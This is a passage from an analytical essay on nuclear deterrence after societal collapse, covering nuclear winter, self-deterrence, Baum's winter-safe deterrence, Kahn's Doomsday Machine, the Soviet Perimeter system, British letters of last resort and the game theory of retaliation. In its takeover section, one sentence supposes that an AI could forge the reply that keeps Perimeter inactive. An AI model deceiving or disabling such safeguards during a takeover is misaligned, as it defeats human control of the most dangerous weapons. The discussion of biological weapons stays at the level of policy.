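Command could fail within hours if the attack began with a strike on headquarters and communications. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, thought that a nuclear war might then continue for weeks as local commanders made uncoordinated decisions. Toon, Robock and colleagues, in *Asia Treads the Nuclear Path*, see a similar danger in South Asia. If India or Pakistan lost its command structure, it is not clear who would control its weapons or what those people would do.

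Such a force might not fire, but an attacker could not count on that. American submarine crews, for example, need codes that arrive with the launch order, so they could not fire if they never received them. A famine or pandemic would leave command intact for longer than a missile strike would.

Supplies would last for weeks or months. Sagan estimated that cities hold about a week's food, and he expected grain stored elsewhere to be largely out of reach once transport and civil order failed. Armed forces keep their own stocks. American missile submarines spend an average of 77 days at sea on each patrol, and their reactors can run for years, so food limits how long they can stay out. If each submarine sails with enough food for 90 days, then on the day of the attack one that had just left port could stay out for 90 more days and one about to return for 13. The average would be about seven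 weeks, or longer with rationing.

A poorly maintained force would take years to become unusable. Solid-fuel missiles can remain ready for a long time, although silos need electricity and their backup generators need fuel. Modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so an unserviced warhead gradually becomes unreliable.

The crews' behaviour is harder to predict. Sailors on patrol can't go home, but guards and mechanics at a land base can, and many might leave to look for their families. Those who stayed would still have to learn who was responsible before the force became unusable. If a force had a 70 percent chance of remaining usable from each month to the next, it would have a 34 percent chance of lasting three months but only about a 1 percent chance of lasting a year. Such a force would last long enough to answer a missile attack, whose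 origin is usually obvious, but probably not long enough to finish investigating a pandemic.

Collapse therefore weakens a country's ability to retaliate well before eliminating it. Anyone who wrecked a nuclear power's society would face weeks or months in which scattered commanders might still destroy cities, and that danger would end only if the collapse lasted.

### How nuclear winter would happen

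A worldwide collapse would also ruin the attacker's own society. Fear of that outcome could deter an attacker, even if retaliation might add little to the damage. This is called self-deterrence, and it doesn't require anyone to survive to retaliate or to identify the attacker. Its best-known form is the fear of nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war.

Nuclear winter would begin with burning cities. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the shock wave damages buildings and starts more fires. If enough fires merge, they become a firestorm, which sucks in air and sends up a huge column of smoke. Toon and colleagues estimate that the Hiroshima firestorm released about 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb itself.

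The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. Once the smoke is about 10 kilometres up, the sun heats it and makes it rise further. Above 20 kilometres there is no rain to wash the soot out, so it can stay there for years and spread around the world. The ground receives less sunlight and cools, and rainfall declines. The hotter upper atmosphere also loses ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light through.

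Cold then damages harvests. In the most studied scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. In the models that Toon and colleagues cite, killing frosts shorten the growing season by 10 to 40 days a year. Over the first five years, China's winter wheat harvest falls by 38 percent and America's maize harvest by 20 percent.

Toon and colleagues suggest that world grain production might fall by a fifth, a yearly loss of about 73 days' consumption. The world's grain stocks equal about 70 days of consumption, so covering the shortfall would exhaust them within roughly a year, while the shortage would continue for about a decade.

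Larger wars would produce more smoke and deeper cooling. Baum (2015), in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, gives these estimates:

| War | Smoke (million tonnes) | Fall in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 1.25°C |
| United States and Russia, about 1,200 weapons | 50 | 4°C |
| United States and Russia, about 4,000 weapons | 150 | 8°C |

Even the smallest of these temperature changes would matter. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by about half a degree according to Baum, or one degree according to Sagan, and caused serious food shortages the following year.

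### Self-assured destruction

Carl Sagan, an astronomer who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, calculated that a first strike on either superpower's missiles and bases on land would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He wrote that such a strike would be national suicide, even if the victim did not "lift a finger to retaliate".

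In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) made the same argument about the smaller arsenals of the 21st century. They concluded that an attack by either Russia or the United States could be suicidal even after the reductions planned under New START.

The earlier formula for the gain an attacker needs can include this harm. Let *h* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that a successful attack rebounds on it, and *H* the loss it would then suffer. The threshold becomes

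V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π + rD + hH

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of success and no fear of retaliation after a success needed a gain of 2.02 units to make attacking worthwhile. If it also sees an even chance that success would cause a famine that does it 100 units of harm, it needs a gain of 52.02 units. Better weapons would not remove this deterrent, because the famine would result from the attack's success.

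The size of *H* varies greatly between countries. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018) estimates the harm a country would suffer from its own nuclear attack if no one retaliated. On average across its simulations, 5 million Americans would starve if the United States used 7,000 weapons, 140,000 if it used 1,000 and none if it used 100. The simulations include both no starvation and far worse famines, and the estimates assume strict rationing from the start.

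Five million deaths would be about 1.5 percent of the U.S. population. That would be the worst disaster in American history, but it would not destroy the country.

Countries with less farmland per person would be in more danger. Pearce and Denkenberger estimate that if trade and industry broke down and food production fell by 10 percent, 70 percent of people in China, 60 percent in Britain and half in India and Pakistan would die, but nobody in the United States, Russia or France would. Most of these deaths result from the assumed breakdown of trade and industry. Without any fall in food production, the Chinese figure would still be 60 percent. "Self-assured destruction" may therefore describe China's position better than that of the United States or Russia, which have the largest arsenals.

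### The dispute over the smoke

Much of the disagreement about nuclear winter is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, expected 180 million tonnes of soot from 4,400 explosions. Pearce and Denkenberger expect 30 million tonnes from 7,000, about a tenth as much per weapon. Among other things, they assume many burning cities would not produce a firestorm.

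*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), an independent review of the evidence requested by Congress, found especially large uncertainties in how cities would burn and in how farming and society would respond. It ran no models of its own and did not predict the effects of any particular war. It proposed that future studies examine attacks with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, because many earlier studies had assumed exchanges far larger than today's arsenals allow.

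Pearce and Denkenberger's model assumes that 1 to 4 percent of the burnt material becomes soot, and that each degree of cooling cuts farm output by 5 to 50 percent. If harm rose in proportion to both, these two ranges alone would make the highest estimate of harm 40 times the lowest.

Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists tend to divide by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. Both groups largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about whether a war would send that much soot so high.

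Ross favours the university scientists and argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. That is a good reason to examine the laboratories' work closely, but it is not evidence of how high smoke from a burning city would rise. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel, which is due to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

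Self-deterrence can work even if the science is uncertain. In the example above, a leader who saw only a 20 percent chance of famine would still need 20 more units of gain to justify an attack. But a leader who wanted to attack could use the dispute as a reason to put the chance at zero.

### Getting around the threshold

An attacker could also try to keep its attack too small to cause nuclear winter. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 warheads and the attacker uses 800. If the victim replied with 300, the total would pass the threshold and cause famine in both countries. The victim might hold back for fear of this, so self-deterrence can weaken the threat of retaliation.

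Sagan thought an attacker would be unwise to rely on this. The victim could immediately destroy a few important cities, or wait some months until much of the smoke had cleared and then retaliate on a large scale. Waiting would require a force that could survive for months, which a collapsing country might not have.

Sagan also worried about accurate warheads of one to ten kilotons that could burrow into the ground before exploding. These would start fewer fires, so several thousand of them might destroy missile silos without causing nuclear winter. Pearce and Denkenberger accept that attacks on nuclear weapons stored far from cities would do less harm to the attacker. Fear of nuclear winter is therefore a stronger reason to avoid burning cities than to avoid attacking an enemy's missiles.

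### Winter-safe deterrence

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed "winter-safe deterrence", which he defined as military force that could meet the nuclear powers' deterrence needs without risking catastrophic nuclear winter. He suggested a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world, choosing a low number because nobody knows how well societies would cope with even a mild nuclear winter.

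Fifty weapons would allow five to ten countries to have five to ten each. Baum accepted that such small arsenals might not survive a first strike or deter well enough, so he looked for other weapons to add to them. He found three types the most promising:

- nuclear weapons that explode at high altitude, where their electromagnetic pulse could destroy electrical equipment across a large country without burning its cities;
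- neutron bombs, which would explode about 900 metres up and kill people with radiation while starting few fires;
- biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

He rejected contagious diseases because they could cause a global catastrophe as severe as nuclear winter.

The suggestion about anthrax drew strong criticism in *The winter-safe deterrence debate*, a written exchange between Baum and Koblentz, Furmanski and colleagues. Gregory Koblentz, a security scholar, argued that a deterrent must promise reliable destruction, whereas the effects of biological weapons are uncertain and defenders can protect themselves with masks, vaccines and drugs. A state that wants its enemy to fear such a weapon must reveal something about it, which helps the enemy prepare. Nuclear powers could display their missiles without this problem.

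Martin Furmanski, drawing on the history of the American weapons programme, argued that wind, temperature, sunlight and the shape of the land can each change the effect of a germ cloud by several orders of magnitude, and that urban air pollution can kill the germs. A retaliating state can't wait for suitable weather. Treatment also works after exposure. Two of the seven postal workers who developed symptoms of inhalation anthrax in 2001 died, whereas experts had predicted a death rate of 90 percent.

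Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that Baum's suggestion would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans all biological weapons, contagious or not. She also disputed that these weapons are cheap. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over the last 20 years of its programme without producing the new agents it wanted. It also failed to build a ballistic missile warhead that could protect living germs as it re-entered the atmosphere.

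Baum replied that these points were "well taken" but asked whether new technology might solve the technical problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this unlikely because living organisms mutate and behave unpredictably. Baum also stressed that his research was preliminary, that governments should not act on it without further study, and that a winter-safe arsenal need not include biological weapons. If he had to choose, though, he would accept damage to the treaty system to avoid a global catastrophe.

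His critics have the stronger argument about biological weapons, but they said little about the rest of the proposal. Electromagnetic weapons look more practical, although a country that detected an incoming missile could not be sure it would explode high above the ground instead of over a city.

Baum also concedes that states might use less destructive weapons more often. He would accept more frequent small wars to avoid one from which civilization might never recover. That may be the right choice, but it weakens self-deterrence, since leaders have less reason to hold back a weapon that can't harm their own country.

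### Diseases that return to the attacker

A contagious disease could rebound on its user more directly than smoke. When Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he warned of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and said they might produce global epidemics. This shows that a government can recognize the danger, but it is weak evidence that fear of a rebound was decisive, because the United States had other reasons to give the weapons up. It had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and Furmanski notes that most of its armed forces had little enthusiasm for biological ones.

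The Soviet record is less encouraging. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Soviet commanders regarded biological weapons as unreliable, partly because the weapons might infect their own troops. The Soviet Union nevertheless continued a large secret programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and it prepared smallpox as a weapon. Fear that disease would spread back to their own side may have discouraged Soviet leaders from using biological weapons, but it did not stop the programme from producing them.

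A vaccine could weaken that fear. States can vaccinate large populations quickly. In 1976, the United States immunized 40 million people against swine flu in three months. But a government that vaccinated its whole population against an obscure disease shortly before an outbreak would make itself the chief suspect. A small group could protect its members without attracting attention. In either case, the disease might mutate until the vaccine no longer worked, and immune survivors would still suffer if the people who supplied their food and medicine died.

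### When self-deterrence fails

Shelters and food stores can protect an attacker in the same way. Sagan warned that leaders might have elaborate shelters while most families could not afford even minimal ones. The people who order an attack may therefore expect to suffer much less than the rest of their country.

A whole country could also prepare. Pearce and Denkenberger think unusual foods, such as mushrooms grown on trees and edible bacteria fed on natural gas, could in theory prevent all starvation in the United States after a nuclear war. Such preparations could save millions of innocent people, but they would also lower *H* for a government considering an attack.

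Other attackers may not believe the warnings. Sagan pointed out that even a doomsday machine can't deter someone who doesn't know it exists, and the same is true of nuclear winter. Ross reports that Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the National Academies' committee in 2023 that the United States is "science-driven" but other nations are not. That comparison is too sweeping, but his concern makes sense, because the prospect of nuclear winter restrains only those who believe in it.

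Self-deterrence also weakens when leaders think a catastrophe is coming anyway. A government that expects its enemy to start a large nuclear war within hours will expect nuclear winter whether or not it strikes first, so that harm doesn't affect its decision. The same thing happens in Tan's model of the AI race.

Zealots may want the harm that would deter others. Someone who seeks human extinction would prefer a disease that kills everyone to one that leaves survivors. The term *hH* then counts towards the attacker's gain, and evidence that the attack would destroy everyone makes the attack more likely. But a cult that expects to survive the catastrophe could still have a reason to stop if it saw proof that its vaccine or shelter would fail.

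## Retaliation arranged before the attack

A government can try to arrange a punishment that does not depend on its own survival. It can build a machine that retaliates automatically, or give orders in advance to people who are likely to outlive it. If such arrangements worked against every kind of attack, an attacker could no longer escape punishment by destroying the government.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

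Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, imagined the most extreme arrangement, a device that could destroy the earth and would cost about $10 billion (Kahn, 1960). Its owner would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set the device off. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would kill himself along with everyone else, whereas most deterrents threaten the population more than the leaders who decide to attack.

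Kahn thought a good deterrent should have six properties, and he judged the machine on each.

| Property | Kahn's judgement of the machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Very hard to stop, because the trigger signal travels faster than a bomb's shock wave and no human can lose the will to act |
| Persuasive | Simple enough for anyone to understand |
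| Cheap | Probably cheap compared with existing weapons |
| Not accident-prone | Less likely to go off by mistake than scattered missiles and bombers, but still too likely |
| Controllable | Unacceptable, because nobody could intervene once the computer had acted |

The machine does better than ordinary weapons on the first five properties, but Kahn rejected it because of the sixth. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and no one would have a chance to reconsider. Giving leaders a manual trigger would not solve the problem. Kahn doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

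A more reliable deterrent can be worse if its failure kills more people. Suppose an ordinary arsenal has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and a failure kills 200 million people. A doomsday machine has only a 0.2 percent chance of failing each year, but a failure kills three billion, the world's population in 1960. The arsenal then causes four million expected deaths a year and the machine six million. This comparison understates the harm from the machine because it leaves out all the people who could have been born later.

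Kahn had worried that some overenthusiastic colonel would ask for a Doomsday Machine. In two years of briefings, he found that almost everyone except some scientists and engineers rejected it. His audiences were also wary of accidents in less extreme systems. In a passage from his books collected in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn offered people a choice between an invulnerable force with a 1 percent risk of accidental war and an accident-proof force that a clever enemy could destroy. Most chose the accident-proof force. If the 1 percent were an annual risk, the chance of an accidental war within 30 years would be 26 percent.

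The machine would even make it easier for zealots to cause human extinction. They would no longer need a weapon that could kill everyone, because five ordinary nuclear bombs would set off the machine.

### Submarines and the letters of last resort

Governments that want to be able to retaliate after their own destruction have mostly relied on submarine crews hidden at sea. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Few people know where it is, and some recent patrols have lasted more than five months.

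A missile submarine's crew still needs authority to fire if an attack has destroyed the government. On taking office, each British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do in that case. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The choices are said to include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and putting the submarine under an ally's command.

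The commander must first establish that the government is gone. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Unlike American crews, British crews can fire without a code from shore, so they could still fire if every headquarters were lost.

The letters of last resort can authorize retaliation after the government has been destroyed, but they cannot identify the attacker, because a prime minister writes them in the first days of a new government and does not know who might attack years later. The commander would have to work out who had attacked from the last messages received, foreign broadcasts, or which country had been hostile beforehand.

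The United States has dealt with the same problem by giving more people the authority to order retaliation. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed that they were still in force in 1993.

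### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer to automating retaliation. Blair described its system after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details. The system is called Perimeter, although many people know it as the Dead Hand. In Blair's account, it works in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio bunker near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
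2. Equipment at the bunker monitors communications with the General Staff and detects nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If communications fail and explosions occur, the equipment sends a launch order through a buried antenna to command missiles up to 600 miles away.
4. The command missiles take off and broadcast the order as they fly over Soviet missile fields for about half an hour.
5. Nuclear missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

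On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command missile, which relayed an order to the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, because a rival government observed the launches, but it is much weaker evidence of what would trigger the system in a war.

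Accounts differ most over the role of people. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Nicholas Thompson, who investigated Perimeter for *Wired*, told KPBS in 2009 that if the system detected a nuclear strike and could not reach the Defence Ministry, the power to launch would pass to a junior official in a bunker. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* places three duty officers in the bunker.

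Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, gives the most careful recent account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He explains that national leaders must first issue a preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible but does not order one. A reserve command post can then order a launch if it confirms nuclear explosions and establishes that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post are lost. How much freedom its operators have is unknown.

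In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode that they could switch on in a dangerous period, after warning the enemy. Podvig infers from Soviet documents that the idea never had enough support and that the system never operated this way. If he is right, someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before launching.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that Perimeter existed. In 2009, the National Security Archive published interviews that an American defence contractor had conducted with former Soviet officials for a 1995 study. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, notes that some of the officials doubted that Perimeter was reliable or even fully deployed, and that the interviews also raised the possibility that it was fully automatic. According to Rijmenants (2010), one official, Vitalii Kataev, described the Dead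 Hand as only one of two triggers for the command missiles. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people using the same name for the missiles and the automatic trigger.

The many articles about Perimeter add little independent confirmation. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system, was an important source for Thompson, and Podvig relies on Yarynich's 2003 book for much of his description of the launch procedure.

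Perimeter is also useful only if some missiles survive the attack. The blog Russian Defense Policy quotes General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, as confirming that the system still works and has been improved, but that it could launch only the missiles left after an enemy's first strike. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive an attack and thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Even a small surviving force could therefore do enormous damage if the launch order reached it.

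### What would set these arrangements off

All these arrangements were designed with nuclear war in mind, and they fit other attacks badly.

| | Nuclear attack and collapse | Pandemic | Global takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Machine | Explosions trigger it, and it needs no target | No trigger | No trigger unless the attacker uses nuclear weapons |
| Submarine with a sealed letter | The commander opens the letter and probably knows who attacked | The commander may open the letter months later without knowing who attacked | The victor may recall the submarine or replace the letter |
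| Perimeter | Designed for this, with targets chosen beforehand | No trigger | The victor may keep it switched off |

A pandemic causes no explosions, and communications might fail only gradually during one. A government could add other triggers, but Kahn's second imaginary device illustrates the difficulty. His "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would have a computer supplied with detailed information about world affairs and a published list of everything the Soviet Union must not do. The machine would destroy the world in response to any violation. Kahn predicted that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine, and that each side's first rule would forbid the other to have one. He also thought nobody could write a list that was both useful and unambiguous, so the first disagreement over its meaning would be fatal.

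To retaliate automatically for a pandemic, a computer would have to determine that the pathogen was released deliberately and identify the culprit, which can take human investigators years. A machine designed to kill everyone would not need to identify the culprit, but it would kill the people who had survived the disease.

Submarine crews could use judgement where a machine could not, but that would not help them identify who released the disease. In the early weeks of a pandemic, the government could still send them ordinary orders, so the prime minister's letter of last resort would matter only after a collapse. By then the crew might know only that Britain had stopped transmitting. Even a cyberattack that shut down power and broadcasting across the country could look much the same to them.

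Nuclear explosions are easier to recognize, but neither Perimeter nor a sealed letter can identify whoever caused them. A target list prepared in advance makes sense if a country has one main enemy. If terrorists destroyed Moscow's command centres with a smuggled bomb while Perimeter was switched on, Russian missiles might fly towards the United States. Automatic retaliation would make it easier to start what Kahn called a "catalytic war", a war between other nations started by an ambitious or desperate third nation.

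Takeovers pose a different problem because the victor could leave communications working. In Thompson's description, Perimeter shuts itself off if it can still reach the Defence Ministry. Someone who had seized the ministry would therefore prevent retaliation by answering the call, and an AI that could forge the reply might do the same. The leadership also has to give the preliminary command, so the system might be inactive if a takeover began without an obvious crisis, and whoever controlled the government could leave it that way.

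A new ruler in London could similarly order the submarine home or write new letters. The crew might suspect something was wrong, but a crew that ignored orders from an apparently lawful government would be dangerous in peacetime. A foreign conqueror without control of the British government would first have to find the submarine, which AI might or might not make easier.

These arrangements therefore help most after a nuclear attack, which is the most likely of the three attacks to leave someone alive to retaliate even without them. They add little against a pandemic, and a takeover carried out carefully might never trigger them.

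### Secrecy and accidents

A deterrent works only if the attacker knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has installed a Doomsday Machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber attacks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) made the same point about Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret from the country it was supposed to deter. Thompson reported that even senior American officials of the period had never heard of it.

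The earlier formula for the gain an attacker needs can be used to calculate how much deterrence is lost by keeping a retaliatory system secret. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of success and would lose 100 units to retaliation. If it believes a successful attack has a 5 percent chance of bringing retaliation, it needs a gain of 7.02 units. A secret system might raise the true chance to 80 percent, but the threshold would rise to 82.02 only if the attacker knew. An attacker that doesn't know and expects a gain between those two amounts still attacks, and the retaliation kills people without having protected anyone.

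The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret because they feared the United States would find a way to disable it. He thought a more interesting reason was that they had also built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate later would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and this required only their own side to know about the system.

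Disclosure might not have persuaded the Americans anyway. Podvig points out that they were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and he doubts that an explanation of its command procedures would have been more convincing. Any government could falsely announce a dead-hand system, and a government that had one could not demonstrate it without revealing how it worked. Britain's arrangement solves part of this problem because everyone can know that the submarines and letters exist, while the submarine's position and the prime minister's instructions remain secret.

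An announced system can still go off by mistake. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported several missile launches from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He may have done less to prevent a nuclear war than popular accounts suggest, because, according to Podvig, Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch. Waiting for explosions protects against faulty satellites, but a fully automatic system could still retaliate after a single accidental detonation or a terrorist bomb, when human leaders could decide not to.

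Soviet designers took accidents seriously. One of their criteria was that an unauthorized launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But this target doesn't establish how likely such a launch actually was, and it covered only the dangers the designers thought of.

Perimeter might have reduced the overall risk of a mistaken launch if it made leaders patient enough. Suppose leaders who fear losing their missiles have a 1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, and a dead-hand system cuts that to 0.4 percent. If the system itself has a 0.1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, the total risk falls to about 0.5 percent, but if its chance is 1 percent, the total rises to about 1.4 percent. Outsiders don't have good estimates of these probabilities, and the people who run the system may not either.

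Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, argued that concentrating on special devices misses a larger danger. In *Omnicide*, he wrote that the United States and Russia each have "an actual Doomsday Machine", meaning their whole apparatus of missiles, people, plans and procedures. He thought a false alarm could set it off and that the resulting nuclear winter would starve nearly everyone. The severity of nuclear winter is disputed, so the name may be an exaggeration. His concern about false alarms does not depend on how severe the winter would be, since a mistaken war that killed a few hundred million people would still be the worst disaster in history.

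Ellsberg would begin by dismantling America's land-based missiles. Their locations are known, so leaders may feel pressure to launch them within minutes of a warning. He claimed that dismantling them would remove the threat of nuclear winter, which seems too optimistic because American submarines carry more warheads than the land-based force. But submarines are hard to find, so leaders don't have to launch their missiles on warning. This gives leaders much of the time to decide that Perimeter was meant to provide, without an automatic trigger.

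### Pandemic weapons as a last deterrent

A state that could not afford submarines might want a cheaper way to threaten a stronger enemy. Kahn expected the most serious interest in Doomsday Machines to come from countries wealthy enough to build one and desperate or ambitious enough to take the risk. He gave Germany in 1933 as an example. Such a state could attack its neighbours and rely on the machine to prevent an invasion, perhaps without even threatening to end the world.

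A contagious disease could serve as the prearranged retaliation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found no evidence that any state had tried to develop biological weapons that could end humanity. But they warned that the logic of mutually assured destruction could give states a reason to develop them in unstable political conditions, or if the Biological Weapons Convention broke down. In the histories they reviewed, at least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century, so the idea of using disease as a weapon would already be familiar to a government that wanted such a deterrent.

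Gopal and colleagues describe how a rogue state might prepare to release a Wildfire pandemic as a "dead-hand switch" to discourage outside interference. Their main worry is that the disease could escape by accident. For a state weapons programme working with a suitable pathogen, most of their estimates of the chance of an accidental pandemic are in single-digit percentages per year. At 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one escape over 20 years would be 33 percent, or 70 percent if three countries independently ran the same risk.

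Those estimates draw on infections in civilian laboratories and past accidents in weapons programmes. A sealed store that nobody handled might be safer than an active programme. But a release mechanism that had to work after its owners were dead would add new ways to fail and would be hard to test.

By Kahn's standards, this weapon would be a worse deterrent than his imaginary doomsday machine. It would be frightening and possibly cheap, but not persuasive because, as Esvelt noted, its owner would have trouble proving that it worked. It would also be more prone to accidents, and nobody could recall it after release. An enemy that had secretly developed a vaccine might suffer less than the neutral countries around it.

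Such a weapon would not solve the original problem, either. Its owner would be trying to prevent an invasion or the overthrow of its government, which most of the world would survive, but the weapon could turn that local defeat into the end of civilization. Thieves or disloyal insiders could also take a weapon they might have been unable to make themselves, and a zealot among them might use it regardless of what its owner had meant to deter.

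### Retaliators beyond the attack's reach

The safest retaliator would be somewhere that no attack on Earth could reach. Janne Korhonen (2013) examined a version of this idea in *MAD with aliens*, a paper on whether hostile aliens might destroy humanity before it became a threat to them. Korhonen argues that a rational attacker would hesitate because it could not be sure of removing everyone able to strike back.

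Distance would be part of the problem. Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it had been 200 years earlier, and its weapons would need at least another 200 years to arrive. In that time, the victims might have built hidden habitats or sent colonists elsewhere. A civilization with no ties to the victims might also attack the aggressor, for fear of being next.

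In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it meets four conditions. It must identify every important target, hit them with enough force, permanently destroy the victims' ability to retaliate, and have no other civilization able and willing to intervene. With a 95 percent chance of meeting each condition, its chance of being punished is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 percent

With a 90 percent chance of meeting each, it rises to about 34 percent.

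The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent and that any failure leads to punishment. Korhonen concedes that survivors might be unable to retaliate or might prefer to stay hidden. If only half of the failures led to punishment, the first figure would fall to about 9 percent. Recovery could also be slower than he suggests. He writes that 5,000 survivors growing at 1 percent a year could reach seven billion in a little over 700 years, but this would take about 1,400 years at that rate. Reaching seven billion in 700 years would require 2 percent growth. Retaliation after such a long delay might still worry an attacker planning for the distant future, but it probably would not worry a human dictator.

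A pandemic on Earth would not reach a self-sufficient, well-armed colony on Mars unless a ship carried the disease there, and a government that took over the Earth might need months to send forces. The colonists could watch events, listen to survivors and wait for good evidence before acting. They would avoid many of the problems of a submarine crew with a dwindling supply of food.

Space colonists' weapons would be most useful against a takeover, because its leaders would be alive and would have a planet to lose. But the colonists might have to threaten billions of innocent people to reach those leaders, and whether they should carry out that threat is a separate question. After a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth, the colonists would have nobody to punish. A zealot who wanted human extinction would have a reason to hold back only because the colonists would survive, whether or not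 they were armed.

Those weapons would also create a new danger, because a colony able to devastate Earth in retaliation could also do so first. Governments on Earth could do little to stop it, since they would have deliberately put the colony beyond their reach. Korhonen calculates that each tonne of a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would carry the energy of about 107 million tonnes of TNT, around twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, though craft sent from Mars would be much slower.

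## Whether it is rational to retaliate when nothing is left to protect

Suppose a submarine crew survives an attack on civilization, knows who was responsible and can still fire. The crew must decide whether to fire even though doing so cannot bring back anyone it was supposed to protect. In the earlier example of a pandemic attack, *w*, the chance that survivors who could retaliate would choose to, was 90 percent. If survivors cared only about what their choice could still achieve, *w* might be zero.

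### A game with two moves

The problem is easiest to see as a game. The attacker moves first and either attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the victim moves second and either retaliates or does nothing. With invented values, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | +50 | −1,000 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −1,010 |

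Retaliation leaves the victim a further 10 units worse off because it spreads fallout, risks another strike on the survivors and kills innocent people whom the victim would rather spare.

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. After an attack, the victim loses 1,000 units if it does nothing and 1,010 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. An attacker who foresees this expects to gain 50 units, so it attacks. If the attacker had believed a threat to retaliate, it would not have attacked, and the victim would have lost nothing.

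This attacker would hold back if it believed the chance of retaliation was above one in three, so the victim has a strong reason to bind itself in advance to retaliate, if it can. Even if an attack were otherwise certain, that commitment would be worth making if it had just over a 1 percent chance of deterring the attacker.

After a limited attack, a government usually has practical reasons to strike back, such as discouraging the next attacker or destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired. An attack that ended civilization would remove most of these reasons, so a threat to retaliate would be least credible against the most destructive attacks.

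### Kavka's paradoxes

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the moral side of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined a nuclear power that relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might release enough fallout to destroy the human race.

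Kavka said that a defender is in a "Special Deterrent Situation" when four things are true:

- To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people in response.
- This intention would very likely deter the attack.
- Both harms are very large, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

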